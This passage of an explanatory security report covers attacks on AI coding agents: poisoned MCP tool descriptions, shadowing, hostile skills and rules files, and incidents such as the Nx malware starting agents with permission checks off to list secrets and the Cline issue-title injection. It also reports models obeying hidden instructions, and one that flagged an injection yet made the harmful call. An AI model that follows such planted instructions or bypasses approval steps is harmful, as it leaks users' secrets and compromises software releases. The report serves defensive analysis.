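Whoever writes an MCP server or a skill can address the model openly, because the harness delivers their text as part of setting up the tool, whereas a browser extension has to forge the user's words. When a harness connects to an MCP server, it requests a list of the server's tools and copies each description into the context, often in or beside the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the conversation. The model therefore receives a stranger's text before the user has asked for anything, and in a place that otherwise holds rules it should follow.

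A poisoned tool description can also influence every request while its server remains connected, whereas a hostile web page affects an agent only if the agent opens it.

### A unit converter that redirects email

Suppose an office worker connects two MCP servers to an assistant. One comes from their email provider and sends messages. The other comes from an unknown developer and converts units, and its code does nothing malicious. In its description, the developer explains what the converter does, then falsely claims that the email tool has to send outgoing messages to a certain address first.

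1. At the start of the session, the harness collects the descriptions from both servers and puts them in the context together.
2. The worker asks the assistant to email a report to a colleague.
3. The model works out how to use the email tool from the text in its context. That includes the converter's note, and no rule says that the converter's author has no authority over email.
4. The model calls the email tool with the attacker's address.
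5. The email provider's server sends the message exactly as requested.

The converter never runs, so reviewing its code or sandboxing it would not help. The log shows one call to a trusted tool. In postmark-mcp, the model made the right call, but the tool's code added a recipient. Here the problem is in the model's call rather than the code, so a model-level safeguard could catch it, such as a classifier that flags a recipient other than the person the worker named.

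Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025), which introduced the term tool poisoning, demonstrated a similar attack in Cursor. The agent sent all emails to the attacker's address even when the user had specified another one, and never mentioned the change. In a second demonstration, the description of an adding tool got the agent to read the user's SSH key and pass it to the tool as an extra value. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but its dialog didn't show the full input, so the user couldn't see the key.

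### Poisoning, shadowing, changed descriptions and rules files

Tool poisoning means putting hostile instructions in a tool's description or in other text that explains the tool to the model. Shadowing is tool poisoning aimed at another server's tool, as in the email example. The *MCPGuard* survey by Wang and colleagues also uses "shadowing" for a tool that takes the same name as a trusted one, so that the harness may call the wrong one.

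A description can also change after the user has approved it, which researchers call a rug pull. The term refers to when the hostile text arrives, so an attack can be both a rug pull and shadowing. The updated descriptions in ETUDE were rug pulls.

Attackers can also put hostile instructions in a repository's project instruction file, often called a rules file, which many coding agents load. This requires no MCP server, and a developer who clones the repository may never open the file.

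Skills raise the same problem. The harness usually puts only a skill's name and short description in the context at first, and the model reads the rest when it selects the skill for a task. *Skill-Inject* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) points out that many defences against prompt injection try to separate instructions from data. Such a defence can treat any instructions to the model in a web page as suspicious, because they shouldn't be there. But a skill or rules file consists of instructions, so the defence has to tell good ones from bad ones.

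### How often did models obey poisoned descriptions?

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from *MCPGuard*'s, was the first large test. It used 1,348 cases built from 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools, though its breakdown by type of attack adds up to 1,497. Each case combined an ordinary request with one added tool whose description was poisoned. An attack succeeded if the model requested a call to a legitimate tool that would carry out the hidden instruction. The researchers examined the requested calls, not their effects.

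The attacks had an average success rate of 36.5% across 20 model settings. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest rate, at 72.8%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but still in less than 3% of cases. Attacks usually failed because the model ignored the hostile text, apparently without recognising it as an attack. In 18.9% of the failures, the model called the poisoned tool itself. Wang and colleagues counted these cases as failures because they were less stealthy, although the description had still influenced the model.

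The researchers used the standard system prompt from MCP's open-source code and added no injection detector, classifier or approval step, so the models' own training was the only model-level safeguard. The results therefore describe 2025 models with very little added protection.

Attacks worked best when they changed one value in a tool call the user wanted, such as an email's recipient. These attacks succeeded in 46.7% of cases on average, compared with 26.7% and 36.7% for two types that made the model call a different tool. This is probably because the model is still doing nearly what the user asked.

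Prompt injections written for tool results did badly when moved into tool descriptions. *MCPTox* tested this with attacks from InjecAgent, an older benchmark. Against one small model, Qwen3-8b with reasoning on, the InjecAgent attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% for those written for *MCPTox*. A tool result is the newest text in the context, whereas a tool description is one of many and may give the model no occasion to act. A model's resistance to hostile web pages is therefore weak evidence that it will resist hostile tools.

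*MCP-ITP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, January 2026) tested how much attacks improve when language models rewrite the poisoned tool descriptions. It used the 548 *MCPTox* cases in which the user's request is unrelated to the poisoned tool, and counted an attack as successful only if that tool never ran. Across 12 model settings, the average success rate rose by about 17 percentage points to 53.4%. Individual rates ranged from 7.4% for Qwen3-8b with reasoning off to 84.2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

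*MCP-ITP* reports refusals and calls to unrelated tools as a single category. Together they made up less than 7% of responses in 10 of the 12 settings. The highest figure was 28.1%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Again, the models had no defense beyond their training. The researchers tested detectors separately, and those results are below.

### Does connecting more servers make it worse?

A hostile server can do more damage when the model also has access to other servers. In *Breaking the Protocol*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) tried to measure how much of the risk comes from MCP itself. They ran 847 attack scenarios on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, once with tools connected through MCP and once with equivalent tools connected directly. The attacks succeeded in 52.8% of cases with MCP and 26.4% without it.

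Most of these attacks put hostile text in documents, tool results or a server's own requests to the model, so the study is better evidence about hostile servers in general than about descriptions. The largest difference was for attacks that spread from one server to another, which succeeded in 61.3% of cases with MCP and 19.7% without it. A single hostile server succeeded 47.8% of the time when it was the only server, and 78.3% when it was one of five.

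Maloyan and Namiot report no refusal rates and describe no detector or classifier in the main test, so the models' training appears to have been the only safeguard. Adding a system prompt instruction never to pass data between servers without the user's confirmation reduced the success rate of cross-server attacks from 61.3% to 47.2%. Blocking all data flow between servers reduced it to 8.7%, but the share of ordinary tasks that the agents completed fell from 94.2% to 61.8%. When the user was asked each time, 31.7% of attacks succeeded and the agents completed 87.4% of tasks. The last two figures assume that users read each question carefully.

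### Are newer models harder to fool?

Early studies found that better models were often easier to attack. A model that follows tool documentation carefully will also follow malicious instructions in it. In *MCPTox*, turning on reasoning raised the attack success rate against Qwen3-8b from 14.0% to 41.8%. *When the Manual Lies* (2026) reports that the five most capable models it tested carried out the hidden instruction in over 89% of cases, and calls this a "Paradox of Capability".

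The newest results fit this pattern less well. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) tested 18 models with 45 attack scenarios in 12 setups. Eleven setups used frameworks, which are software libraries for building agents, and one used OpenAI's programming interface without a framework. Attacks succeeded in 49.7% of tests against Amazon Nova Pro but only 0.4% against Claude Fable 5. Against Claude Opus 4.8, 8 of 530 attacks succeeded, and the model explicitly refused 223 times (42%), citing the poisoned description. No model in *MCPTox* had a refusal rate as high as 3%.

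Noticing the attack wasn't always enough. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes identified the text as a prompt injection and then made the harmful call anyway.

The overall success rate was 22.9%, but the successes varied widely in severity. Unlike *MCPTox*, the study ran the tools and used a separate server to check whether stolen data arrived. In 64.9% of the successful attacks, the only evidence was that the agent had called the attacker's tool. In 23.0% it had also contacted the attacker's server, and in 12.1% the server received the secret. Confirmed theft therefore occurred in fewer than 3% of all tests.

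None of the frameworks had a deliberate defence against poisoned descriptions. Attacks succeeded 23% to 26% of the time on nine of them. The rate was 16.6% on Pydantic AI, which rejects tools with duplicate names and so stops one form of shadowing, and 4.6% on AG2, because it restricts how tools run. Shaikh and Montaruli reported the problem to four vendors in five disclosures, and the vendors rejected all five.

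The choice of harness mattered far more in ETUDE, perhaps because ETUDE tested finished coding agents, which come with their own detailed prompts, while a framework may leave most of the prompt to the developer.

Success rates depend heavily on the choice of test cases, so their decline shouldn't be read as a precise trend. GPT-4o followed the hostile instructions almost 100% of the time in *When the Manual Lies*, but in *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) tool poisoning succeeded against the same model in 25.1% of runs. The type of attack matters too. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) tested tools offered by web pages, and one attack based on misleading descriptions worked 38% of the time on Claude Opus 4.6 and 78% on GPT-5.4. Attacks that needed only the presence of a hostile tool still succeeded 94% to 100% of the time on average against the newer models.

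### Hostile skills

Schmotz and colleagues tested 202 combinations of a hostile instruction and an ordinary task in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. Some instructions were plainly harmful, such as encrypting the user's files and deleting the originals. These succeeded 8.5% of the time with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 68.3% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, the lowest and highest rates. Other instructions, such as uploading a backup after each edit, could be legitimate in some settings. When models had no rule about whether the action was allowed, they followed them 41.0% to 79.0% of the time.

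Adding one sentence to the skill's short description made the attack stronger. In the three models tested with and without the sentence, the average rate of following the ambiguous instructions rose from 46.8% to 64.5%. The description is the part of the skill that the harness loads at the start, so this result supports the idea that early text in the system prompt has extra influence.

A hostile skill can contain a harmful code example that the agent copies into its own work and then runs, so the skill doesn't have to instruct the model to do anything unusual. Qu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems*, generated 1,070 skills with poisoned code examples or configuration templates and tested each one in eight combinations of harness and model. The table shows the results, and its "refused" column includes cases in which the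 harness, not the model, stopped the task.

| Harness and model | Refused | Wrote harmful code but didn't run it | Ran it | Technical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6** | 85.9% | 11.1% | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| **Claude Code, GLM-4.7** | 81.9% | 14.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| **Claude Code, MiniMax-M2.5** | 78.0% | 7.2% | 13.3% | 1.5% |
| **OpenHands, Sonnet 4.6** | 65.4% | 11.2% | 10.7% | 12.6% |
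| **OpenHands, GLM-4.7** | 56.4% | 6.4% | 27.1% | 10.1% |
| **OpenHands, MiniMax-M2.5** | 8.5% | 1.5% | 25.5% | 64.5% |
| **Codex, GPT-5.4** | 27.4% | 7.8% | 3.8% | 61.0% |
| **Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 79.4% | 9.8% | 4.2% | 6.5% |

OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, had no safeguard beyond the model's training. Claude Code added permission checks and limits on which folders the agent could use, Codex ran in a sandbox, and Gemini CLI used Google's cloud safety filters.

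In Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, the poisoned examples got past safeguards that had stopped all ordinary hostile instructions in the same skills. The one skill that all three models ran in Claude Code added an outside address to the places where pip looks for packages. This looked like routine setup, and the harm would come later, when someone installed a package.

Two of the rows need care because some runs ended in errors. Excluding those runs, MiniMax-M2.5 in OpenHands ran the harmful code about 72% of the time, and GPT-5.4 in Codex about 10%. The refusal figures may also overstate how often models recognised an attack. In one case, the researchers counted it as a refusal when GLM-4.7 said it lacked permission to read the input file and asked what the user wanted.

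The harness seems to have mattered a good deal for both GLM-4.7 and Sonnet 4.6. With GLM-4.7, Claude Code stopped 219 attacks that OpenHands let through. With Sonnet, it stopped only five such attacks, and Qu and colleagues conclude from this difference that a strongly trained model makes the harness's protections nearly redundant. But Sonnet ran 25 of the hostile skills in Claude Code and 115 in OpenHands. Most of the increase apparently came from skills for which Sonnet had written the harmful code in Claude Code without running it.

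The researchers reported the weaknesses to the makers of all four tools. In response, OpenHands added a warning to its system prompt that repository content, including rules files, is untrusted. In a retest of three attacks that had previously succeeded, all three ended in refusals, but three cases are too few to show how well the warning works in general.

### Why is hostile text hard to scan for?

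Invariant Labs recommends checking a hash, or fingerprint, of each tool description before use. This should catch a rug pull, but not a description that was hostile from the start.

A different problem for scanners that read the text is that the same text can be harmless in one company and hostile in another. For example, a skill might tell the agent to upload each edited presentation to a backup server. The agent should do this if the company runs the server, but if a stranger runs it, the upload hands them the company's documents.

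Schmotz and colleagues tested this by adding a company policy to the system prompt that either allowed or forbade the action. For the same three models, forbidding it reduced the average rate at which they followed the instruction from 46.8% to 26.1%. Allowing it also reduced the rate slightly, to 43.1%, although it should have raised it. The models seem to have become more cautious because the policy mentioned security, without identifying which action it allowed.

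Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) demonstrated in *Exploiting LLM Agent Supply Chains via Payload-less Skills* that some attacks also leave no code for a scanner to find.

The scanners that researchers have tested on descriptions and skills vary widely:

| Scanner | Hostile items caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed text patterns on tool descriptions**, tested by Shaikh and Montaruli | 20 of 45 | 9 of 125 |
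| **AI-Infra-Guard on tool descriptions**, tested by Li and colleagues for *MCP-ITP* | 17.2% of handwritten attacks, 1.0% of rewritten ones | None reported |
| **A language-model detector on the same descriptions** | 77.4% of handwritten attacks, 31.4% of rewritten ones | None reported |
| **SkillScan on skills**, tested by Qu and colleagues | 90.7% of 1,070 | None reported |
| **Language models as judges of skills**, tested by Schmotz and colleagues | Most | 1% to 12% of clean skills |

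"None reported" means that the paper gives no false-alarm rate. Without one, a high detection rate is hard to interpret, because a scanner that rejected everything would also catch every attack.

Even a low rate of false alarms becomes a burden in a large public registry. The fixed patterns wrongly flagged 7.2% of harmless descriptions. At that rate, they would raise over 12,000 false alarms across the roughly 177,000 community tools that Kan and colleagues counted, and would still miss more than half of the attack types.

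*MCP-ITP* lowered detection rates by rewriting attacks with feedback from a detector, and the new descriptions also got past other detectors. A scanner's score on attacks that weren't written to evade scanners therefore probably overstates its performance against someone who can test their text before publishing it. SkillScan's 90.7% is high, but it missed 99 skills, and 27 of those also got past a model.

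The language-model judges came closest to being useful in practice, since they approved nearly all clean skills and rejected most hostile ones. But many still rejected skills after a policy had explicitly authorised the suspicious action. *SkillJect* (2026) cites research with similar findings, in which scanners given only the skill tended to overestimate how many were malicious, and scanners also given the surrounding repository made more reliable judgements. A check made just before the agent acts would have even more information, including the user's request, the file to be sent and its destination.

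## How do prompt injection and supply-chain attacks lead to each other?

Malware on a developer's machine can start the developer's coding agent and give it a request, which the agent then treats as the user's own. A poisoned tool description, by contrast, has no effect until the user starts the agent and gives it something to do. An attacker can also go in the other direction, using an injected instruction to reach the credentials a project uses to publish its software.

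### A wiping prompt in Amazon Q

In July 2025, an attacker added code to the VS Code extension for Amazon Q Developer, which had nearly one million installs according to TechRadar's *Amazon's AI coding agent was hacked* (2025). The code would start Amazon Q's command-line agent with its approval prompts off and tell it to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon shipped the code in version 1.84.0.

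The attacker broke in through Amazon's automatic builds of proposed changes to the extension, without involving a model. AWS (2025) reports that the attacker used one of these builds to copy a GitHub access token from the build machine's memory. The token had broader rights than it should have, as AWS acknowledges in *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), so the attacker could change the extension's source code directly. AWS now advises its customers not to build strangers' changes automatically and to remove write permissions that a build doesn't need, either of which would have stopped this attack.

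Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* (2025) reconstructed the order of events from public GitHub records. On 13 July the attacker added the prompt, and 20 minutes later changed the packaging script so that only production builds would include it, which means tests of the extension would have found nothing. Amazon released the malicious version, 1.84.0, on 17 July. It removed the attacker's change the next day and released a clean version about 31 hours after releasing 1.84.0. It published its security bulletin only on 23 July, the day the news site 404 Media broke the story.

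AWS says a syntax error stopped the malicious code from changing anything. NVD's *CVE-2025-8217 Detail* (2025) specifies that the code ran when VS Code loaded the extension, but the error prevented it from calling the agent successfully. So no model received the prompt through the extension, and the incident doesn't show whether a model would have obeyed it.

In 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*, the attacker says they wanted to expose Amazon's "security theater" and could have done much more damage. The claim about damage is believable because code in an extension can delete files without using an agent.

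### How much did AI agents help the Nx attackers?

On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of several npm packages for Nx, a build tool for software projects with about 6 million installs a week. These versions stayed on npm for about four hours. The malware in them stole data with its own code and also gave instructions to AI agents, so the attack allows a rough comparison of the two methods.

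Juri Strumpflohner (2025) explains in *S1ngularity* that the attackers got in through an automatic check in Nx that copied the title of each proposed change into a shell command. An attacker could put commands in a title, and Nx's build machine would run them. The attackers used this to run the publishing job with their own script, which stole the project's npm token. Nx had already fixed the check on its main branch, but the security company Socket points out that the vulnerable version survived in outdated branches.

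When someone installed a malicious version, a script collected their environment variables and GitHub and npm tokens, then published them in a new public repository under their GitHub account. The script also looked for Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon Q's command-line agent. If it found one, it started the agent with permission checks switched off and asked it to list files that were likely to hold secrets. The malware then uploaded files from the list.

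Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* examined the leaked data of more than a thousand victims. About half had at least one of the three agents installed, and some of those agents lacked credit or a working login. Claude refused in almost a quarter of its interactions, and Gemini refused less often. Almost a quarter of the Gemini runs failed because Gemini CLI could work only inside the current folder by default. In many other cases, the agent searched only Nx's folder and returned the same 14 or 15 harmless files.

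Wiz concludes that the AI step succeeded in under a quarter of cases. It doesn't say whether those cases include victims without an AI agent, but they probably do, because the leaked files came from 225 of the thousand or more users. If so, the success rate among victims with an agent could have been as high as 45%, although some of the files uploaded contained nothing of value.

Wiz found fewer than 100 valid secrets, mostly keys for AI services and cloud platforms, in over 20,000 files from the AI step. The attack as a whole leaked more than 2,000 secrets. If the two counts are comparable, the agents contributed less than 5% of the stolen secrets, and ordinary code stole the rest.

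Ordinary code also made the next phase possible, because the malware itself had collected the GitHub tokens that the attackers used. With those stolen tokens, they took over at least 480 accounts and made more than 6,700 private repositories public. Almost 90% of the tokens still worked more than a day after GitHub had taken down the repositories that exposed them.

The attackers kept rewriting the prompt, which suggests they had noticed that the AI step was going badly. Paul McCarty (*Analysing the AI used in the Nx Attack*, 2025) found four versions of the prompt in packages published over about two hours, and ran each one several times on a test Mac. The table shows how often each version succeeded, which roughly means that the agent produced a list of files.

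| Prompt version | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Wallets and key files** | 0% | 100% |
| **2. Text files, described as an authorised security test** | 100% | 50% |
| **3. Text and configuration files** | 20% | 0% |
| **4. Configuration files, without source code** | 50% | 50% |

These percentages come from very few runs. McCarty ran version 3 ten times on Claude, but the text describes only two runs of version 2 on Gemini, one of which worked. A long list of files also isn't necessarily useful. With version 2, Claude listed 181,071 files, including readme files and licences from system folders.

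McCarty and Wiz disagree about version 2. Wiz says that mentioning a security test led to refusals on victims' machines, whereas in McCarty's tests Claude complied every time. Victims may have had other model versions or settings, and tests on one Mac are limited evidence. Both report that no version worked reliably on every agent.

It isn't obvious why the attackers wanted an agent, since version 1 listed the folders and file names to look for, and a short script could have searched for them. Wiz suggests that AI made the malware more flexible and might have helped it avoid detection.

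### A worm that installs its own MCP server

In February 2026 Socket reported a slower campaign that also used an agent. Socket's *SANDWORM_MODE* describes at least 19 malicious npm packages, most of them look-alikes. Three imitated Claude Code and one imitated OpenClaw. Another imitated supports-color, a package that checks whether a terminal can display colours, and the copy still performed that check correctly.

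The malware was a worm, a program that spreads by itself. When a program loaded one of the packages, the malware collected npm and GitHub tokens, environment variables and cryptocurrency keys. It then waited 48 to 96 hours on a developer's machine, but continued immediately on a build server. Next, it used stolen tokens to publish infected versions of the victim's packages and to add a malicious dependency to the victim's repositories.

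It also wrote an MCP server into a hidden folder and registered it in the settings of Claude Code, Claude Desktop, Cursor, Continue and Windsurf. The server offered three tools with ordinary names, such as one for checking code. Each tool's description contained instructions for the model to read the user's SSH keys, cloud credentials and other secrets, pass them to the tool and not mention it. This is tool poisoning as described in the previous section, except that the user never had to choose the server. The server would also have remained after the user removed the look-alike package, since removing the package doesn't clean up the assistant's settings.

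The AI step may not have worked well. In *SANDWORM_MODE*, an analysis for the security company Endor Labs, Kiran Raj (2026) found that the server only saved the secrets to a file on the victim's disk, and that neither the server nor the rest of the malware contained code to send that file to the attacker. Raj suggests the feature was unfinished, or the attacker planned to collect the file later. The worm's other uploads did work, without using a model, and already included cloud credentials and SSH keys.

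Raj nevertheless writes that the investigation "confirms active exploitation" of AI assistants. The evidence presented is the malware's code, which shows what the attacker intended but not that any assistant obeyed. Socket's description of the worm as a pre-release build seems more accurate. The worm contained a switch for testing against a private copy of the registry, and two of its most alarming features, wiping the user's home folder and using a local language model to rewrite the worm's code, were turned off.

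Endor Labs' scanner flagged the packages two to five minutes after publication, because each had a large block of disguised code and the same author had published several similar packages. Detection is harder once the worm is running. CrowdStrike's *Denying the Worm* (2026) investigated 14 of its behaviours as possible warning signs. Nine produced some signal, but only two were reliable enough for customer alerts. The worm's activity is hard to distinguish from normal work because coding assistants also run commands, edit settings files and contact outside services, and automated build systems publish packages all day. The delay between installation and suspicious behaviour also helps the attacker, because a company may no longer have a record of the installation by then.

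### From an issue title to a Cline release

In each of these attacks, the attacker got code onto the victim's machine before turning to the AI agent. In the Cline case, the attacker instead gained access through the agent.

Cline is an open-source coding agent, available as an editor extension and as a command-line tool. On 21 December 2025 its developers set up Claude to sort new issues, the public bug reports and requests that anyone can post on a project's GitHub page. The security researcher Adnan Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, described how a single issue could lead to a malicious release of Cline itself:

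1. The attacker posts an issue with an instruction in its title. Cline's automatic job copied the title into Claude's prompt, and a setting let anyone with a GitHub account start the job. Cline could have required a maintainer's approval for issues from strangers.

2. Claude follows the instruction. Cline had given it tools for running shell commands, editing files and using the web. Sorting issues requires little more than reading files and a few GitHub commands, so Khan recommends allowing only those. Without a shell, Claude could not have taken the next step.

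3. Claude installs a package that the title names. The address appears to belong to Cline's repository, but the code comes from the attacker's copy of it. A script in the package runs during installation, before Claude can inspect it. Cline could have blocked installation scripts, or run the job in a sandbox with access to only a few approved addresses.

4. The script plants malicious files in a shared cache, where GitHub keeps downloaded dependencies so that later jobs run faster. The sorting job could not change Cline's code or read its publishing credentials. But, as Willison (2026) explains, it shared a cache with the job that published Cline's nightly test version, and both looked up their dependencies under the same name. By filling the cache past its 10 GB limit, an attacker could make GitHub delete the genuine files and then put others in their place. Khan's advice is that a job with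 publishing credentials should never use a cache.

5. The nightly job loads the planted files, which run and copy its credentials. These would have been less useful if they had worked only for test versions. However, the two editor marketplaces tied credentials to the publisher rather than to one extension, and on npm the test and normal versions belonged to the same package. A separate publisher account and package for test versions would have contained the damage.

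6. The attacker publishes a malicious version with a stolen credential. Cline already had a safer method, in which npm accepts a release directly from the project's build system and no long-lived token is needed. But npm still accepted the old token as well. Cline could have closed that path by abolishing the token when it adopted the new method.

None of these controls is specific to AI, and none depends on Claude recognising the instruction as an attack. However, requiring approval for each issue removes some of the benefit of automatic sorting, and builds take longer without a cache.

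The Nx attackers had entered in almost the same way, with commands in the title of a proposed change. Nx's mistake was a programming error a code reviewer could have pointed to, whereas Cline's job was working as designed when it passed the attacker's title to Claude. The weakness came from giving Claude a shell, which Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) says amounted to giving every GitHub user shell access.

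### The token that stayed active

Khan reported the problem to Cline on 1 January 2026 and tried three more times to reach the company over the following weeks. It didn't respond until Khan published the details on 9 February. Cline then removed the vulnerable jobs within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials.

The next day, an anonymous person emailed Khan and claimed to have working credentials for Cline on npm and on Open VSX, one of the two marketplaces. Khan told Cline, which replied on 11 February that it had revoked every old credential.

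Cline had deleted the wrong npm token. It had checked its work on an npm management page that showed no active tokens, but the page didn't list the exposed one. At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. Trying the old token to see whether npm rejected it would have been a more reliable check, and Cline now requires such a test.

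The only functional change in version 2.3.0 was an installation script that also installed OpenClaw, the open-source assistant discussed earlier. Cline's own program was identical to the previous version. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later and marked the bad one as deprecated, which warns people against using it. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Sai Likhith, 2026) reports about 4,000 downloads, though fewer people may have been affected.

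The editor extension was not affected because Cline had successfully replaced the marketplace credentials on 9 February. Cline had recently announced 5 million installs, so the same weakness could have led to far more than the 4,000 downloads if it had been exploited a week earlier.

Cline says the unwanted OpenClaw installation posed no security risk, and Endor Labs' *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* judged the impact low. Likhith calls OpenClaw dangerous to install without consent because it has broad access to the machine and can keep running in the background. Likhith also cites the flaw that let websites take over OpenClaw, but the script installed the latest version, where that flaw was already fixed. Cline's assessment fits what happened on 17 February better, although the attacker could have installed anything.

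Likhith's company, StepSecurity, flagged the release 14 minutes after it appeared. An individual account, rather than Cline's build system, had published it, and it lacked provenance, the signed evidence of a package's source and how it was built. The malicious Nx packages had also lacked provenance, which is how Nx's developers knew the packages hadn't come from the project's own build system. In both cases npm let people install the packages anyway. Developers who wait a day or two before installing new versions would have avoided both.

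### What is known about the attacker

Khan did not publish version 2.3.0, and the evidence for Khan's research differs from the evidence for the attack. Khan tested the injection on a copy of Cline's repository with a personal API key, and says that Claude Opus 4.5 ran the harmless test code in every attempt, but doesn't give the number of attempts. The remaining steps follow from how Cline had configured its jobs, and Khan had used the same cache technique in other security reports.

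Someone else attacked Cline's real repository. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Michael Bargury (2026) recovered a deleted issue from a public archive of GitHub activity. An account unconnected to Khan had posted the issue on 28 January, twelve days before Khan's article, and its injected instruction closely resembled Khan's. Khan had been testing in a public repository, where anyone could read the attempts. The account posted more test issues over the next few days.

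Khan also noticed odd failures in Cline's nightly jobs between 31 January and 3 February. The failures matched a trace left by Khan's public cache-poisoning tool, which suggests someone had used it and reached at least step 5.

Bargury concludes with high confidence that this account stole the npm token and published version 2.3.0. The dates fit, but the script that the injected instruction would have installed is gone, and no public evidence directly ties the account to the release. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* says nobody has publicly confirmed how the thief obtained the token, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* (2026) says only that the attacker "reportedly" exploited the workflow. The chain in Khan's article is the most likely explanation, and no rival explanation has much support.

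The attacker's motive is even less certain. Bargury thinks the account belonged to a bug hunter, someone who looks for security flaws in hope of a reward, because it had recently tested a practice repository that the software company New Relic had set up for such people. The harmless change in version 2.3.0 supports this. But a bug hunter could have proved the flaw existed by showing Cline the token, without installing unwanted software on strangers' machines.

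### Where a refusal counts

In the Amazon Q and Nx attacks, ordinary software delivered the prompt to many machines, but the prompt worked only if an agent on each machine followed it, so each refusal protected one user. If Claude refused a quarter of the time, the attackers lost about a quarter of what they might have gained through Claude but kept everything the malware had taken directly.

An attacker who targets a project like Cline needs an agent to obey only once. Suppose a model follows an injected instruction in 1% of attempts, and the attacker posts 100 issues. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

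1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

In practice the attempts won't be fully independent, and a maintainer may become suspicious long before the hundredth issue. Still, a refusal rate that would greatly reduce the harm from something like the Nx malware protects a release process much less. Once one attempt succeeds, the attack continues as ordinary code that the project's users install, and it no longer depends on a model following injected instructions.

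In these cases, an agent can turn text into an action with someone else's privileges, and software distribution can repeat one success on thousands of machines. Who can best prevent the harm depends on whether the prompt injection or the supply-chain attack comes first. In the Nx attack, thousands of developers would have had to secure their own agents, whereas a few maintainers could have stopped the Cline attack by removing one tool from one automatic job.

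The two directions could also form a loop. A poisoned release could start an agent on a maintainer's machine, and the agent could help publish the next poisoned release. SANDWORM_MODE came closest to this. It spread through maintainers' packages and gave instructions to their assistants, but it spread using stolen tokens and ordinary code, and did not depend on the assistants following those instructions.

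## Why do AI agents install malicious packages?

The Cline agent installed a malicious package because an attacker put an instruction to do so in an issue title, but agents can also install malicious packages without such an instruction. When a task needs a package, the agent may get a name from the model's training, a search, or the project's documents, and attackers can exploit each of these sources.

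### Names from memory

Language models sometimes name packages that don't exist, which researchers call package hallucination. This is usually a nuisance, because the installation fails and the agent looks for the right name. But anyone can register an unused name on npm or PyPI, and if an attacker registers the one the model made up, the installation succeeds and runs the attacker's code. This attack is called slopsquatting, a term that *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation. Unlike typosquatting, which relies on people mistyping a package name, it relies on the model's mistakes.

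In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. The models named 2.23 million packages, 19.7% of which did not exist. The average share of nonexistent packages was 5.2% for the commercial models, all versions of GPT, and 21.7% for the open models.

An invented package name is useful to an attacker only if the model keeps suggesting it. The researchers took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name reappeared in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. An attacker with access to the same model could find the recurring names by asking it similar questions.

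In April 2026, Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models (*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*). The share of package names that were invented ranged from 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini. The best model in the 2024 study scored 3.59%, so the rate for commercial models has barely changed. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model, scored 4.8%, far below the 2024 average for open models. But that average came mostly from small models, which still do badly. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports an average of 24.7% in Python across eight models, some of them very small.

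The comparison over time is rough, because Spracklen and colleagues also asked the models to list the packages their code needed, while Churilov counted only the package names that appeared in the answers. Churilov didn't test agents that can look names up, and these probably invent fewer.

There is little evidence of real attacks. Of the 2,282 invented names in Churilov's study, 25 (1.1%) were registered within about six months. At least one of those packages contained malware, and npm removed it. That doesn't show that the attacker chose the name because models invent it, or that any agent installed the package. The models also suggested at least 23 other names that had been used for malware in the past. npm has put placeholders on 13 of these, which should stop attackers from reusing them.

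If a model invents 4% of the names it gives, and strangers register 1.1% of invented names, then

0.04 × 0.011 ≈ 0.00044,

or about one package mention in 2,300 would lead to a newly registered package, which might be harmless. The true figure could be higher, because a sensible attacker would register the names that models invent most often. Churilov found 104 names that all five models invented. The list was public by accident for six months, and in that time someone registered only one of them, as an empty package. The sample was too small to rule out a modest effect of publishing the names.

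Harmless experiments suggest that users would install a malicious package if its name were well chosen. tianpan.co's *The Package Your Agent Hallucinated Now Exists* (2026) describes a researcher who registered an empty package under a Python package name that AI models often invent. It had over 30,000 downloads in three months, though some were probably automated. The package also appeared in the installation instructions for a large technology company's project.

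Slopsquatting starts with a model's own error, since the model reads no hostile text before it chooses the package name. Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, found that models also invent addresses for code repositories (in up to 85% of cases) and skills (in up to 100%). An attacker can register one of those addresses and put instructions for the agent there, so the error can lead to prompt injection.

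### Packages that advertise to agents

An agent searching for a package has to rely partly on the author's description of it. The PromptMink campaign, which the security company ReversingLabs reported in April 2026, seems to have exploited this. *Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026) lists 60 packages and more than 300 versions over seven months, nearly all for cryptocurrency developers.

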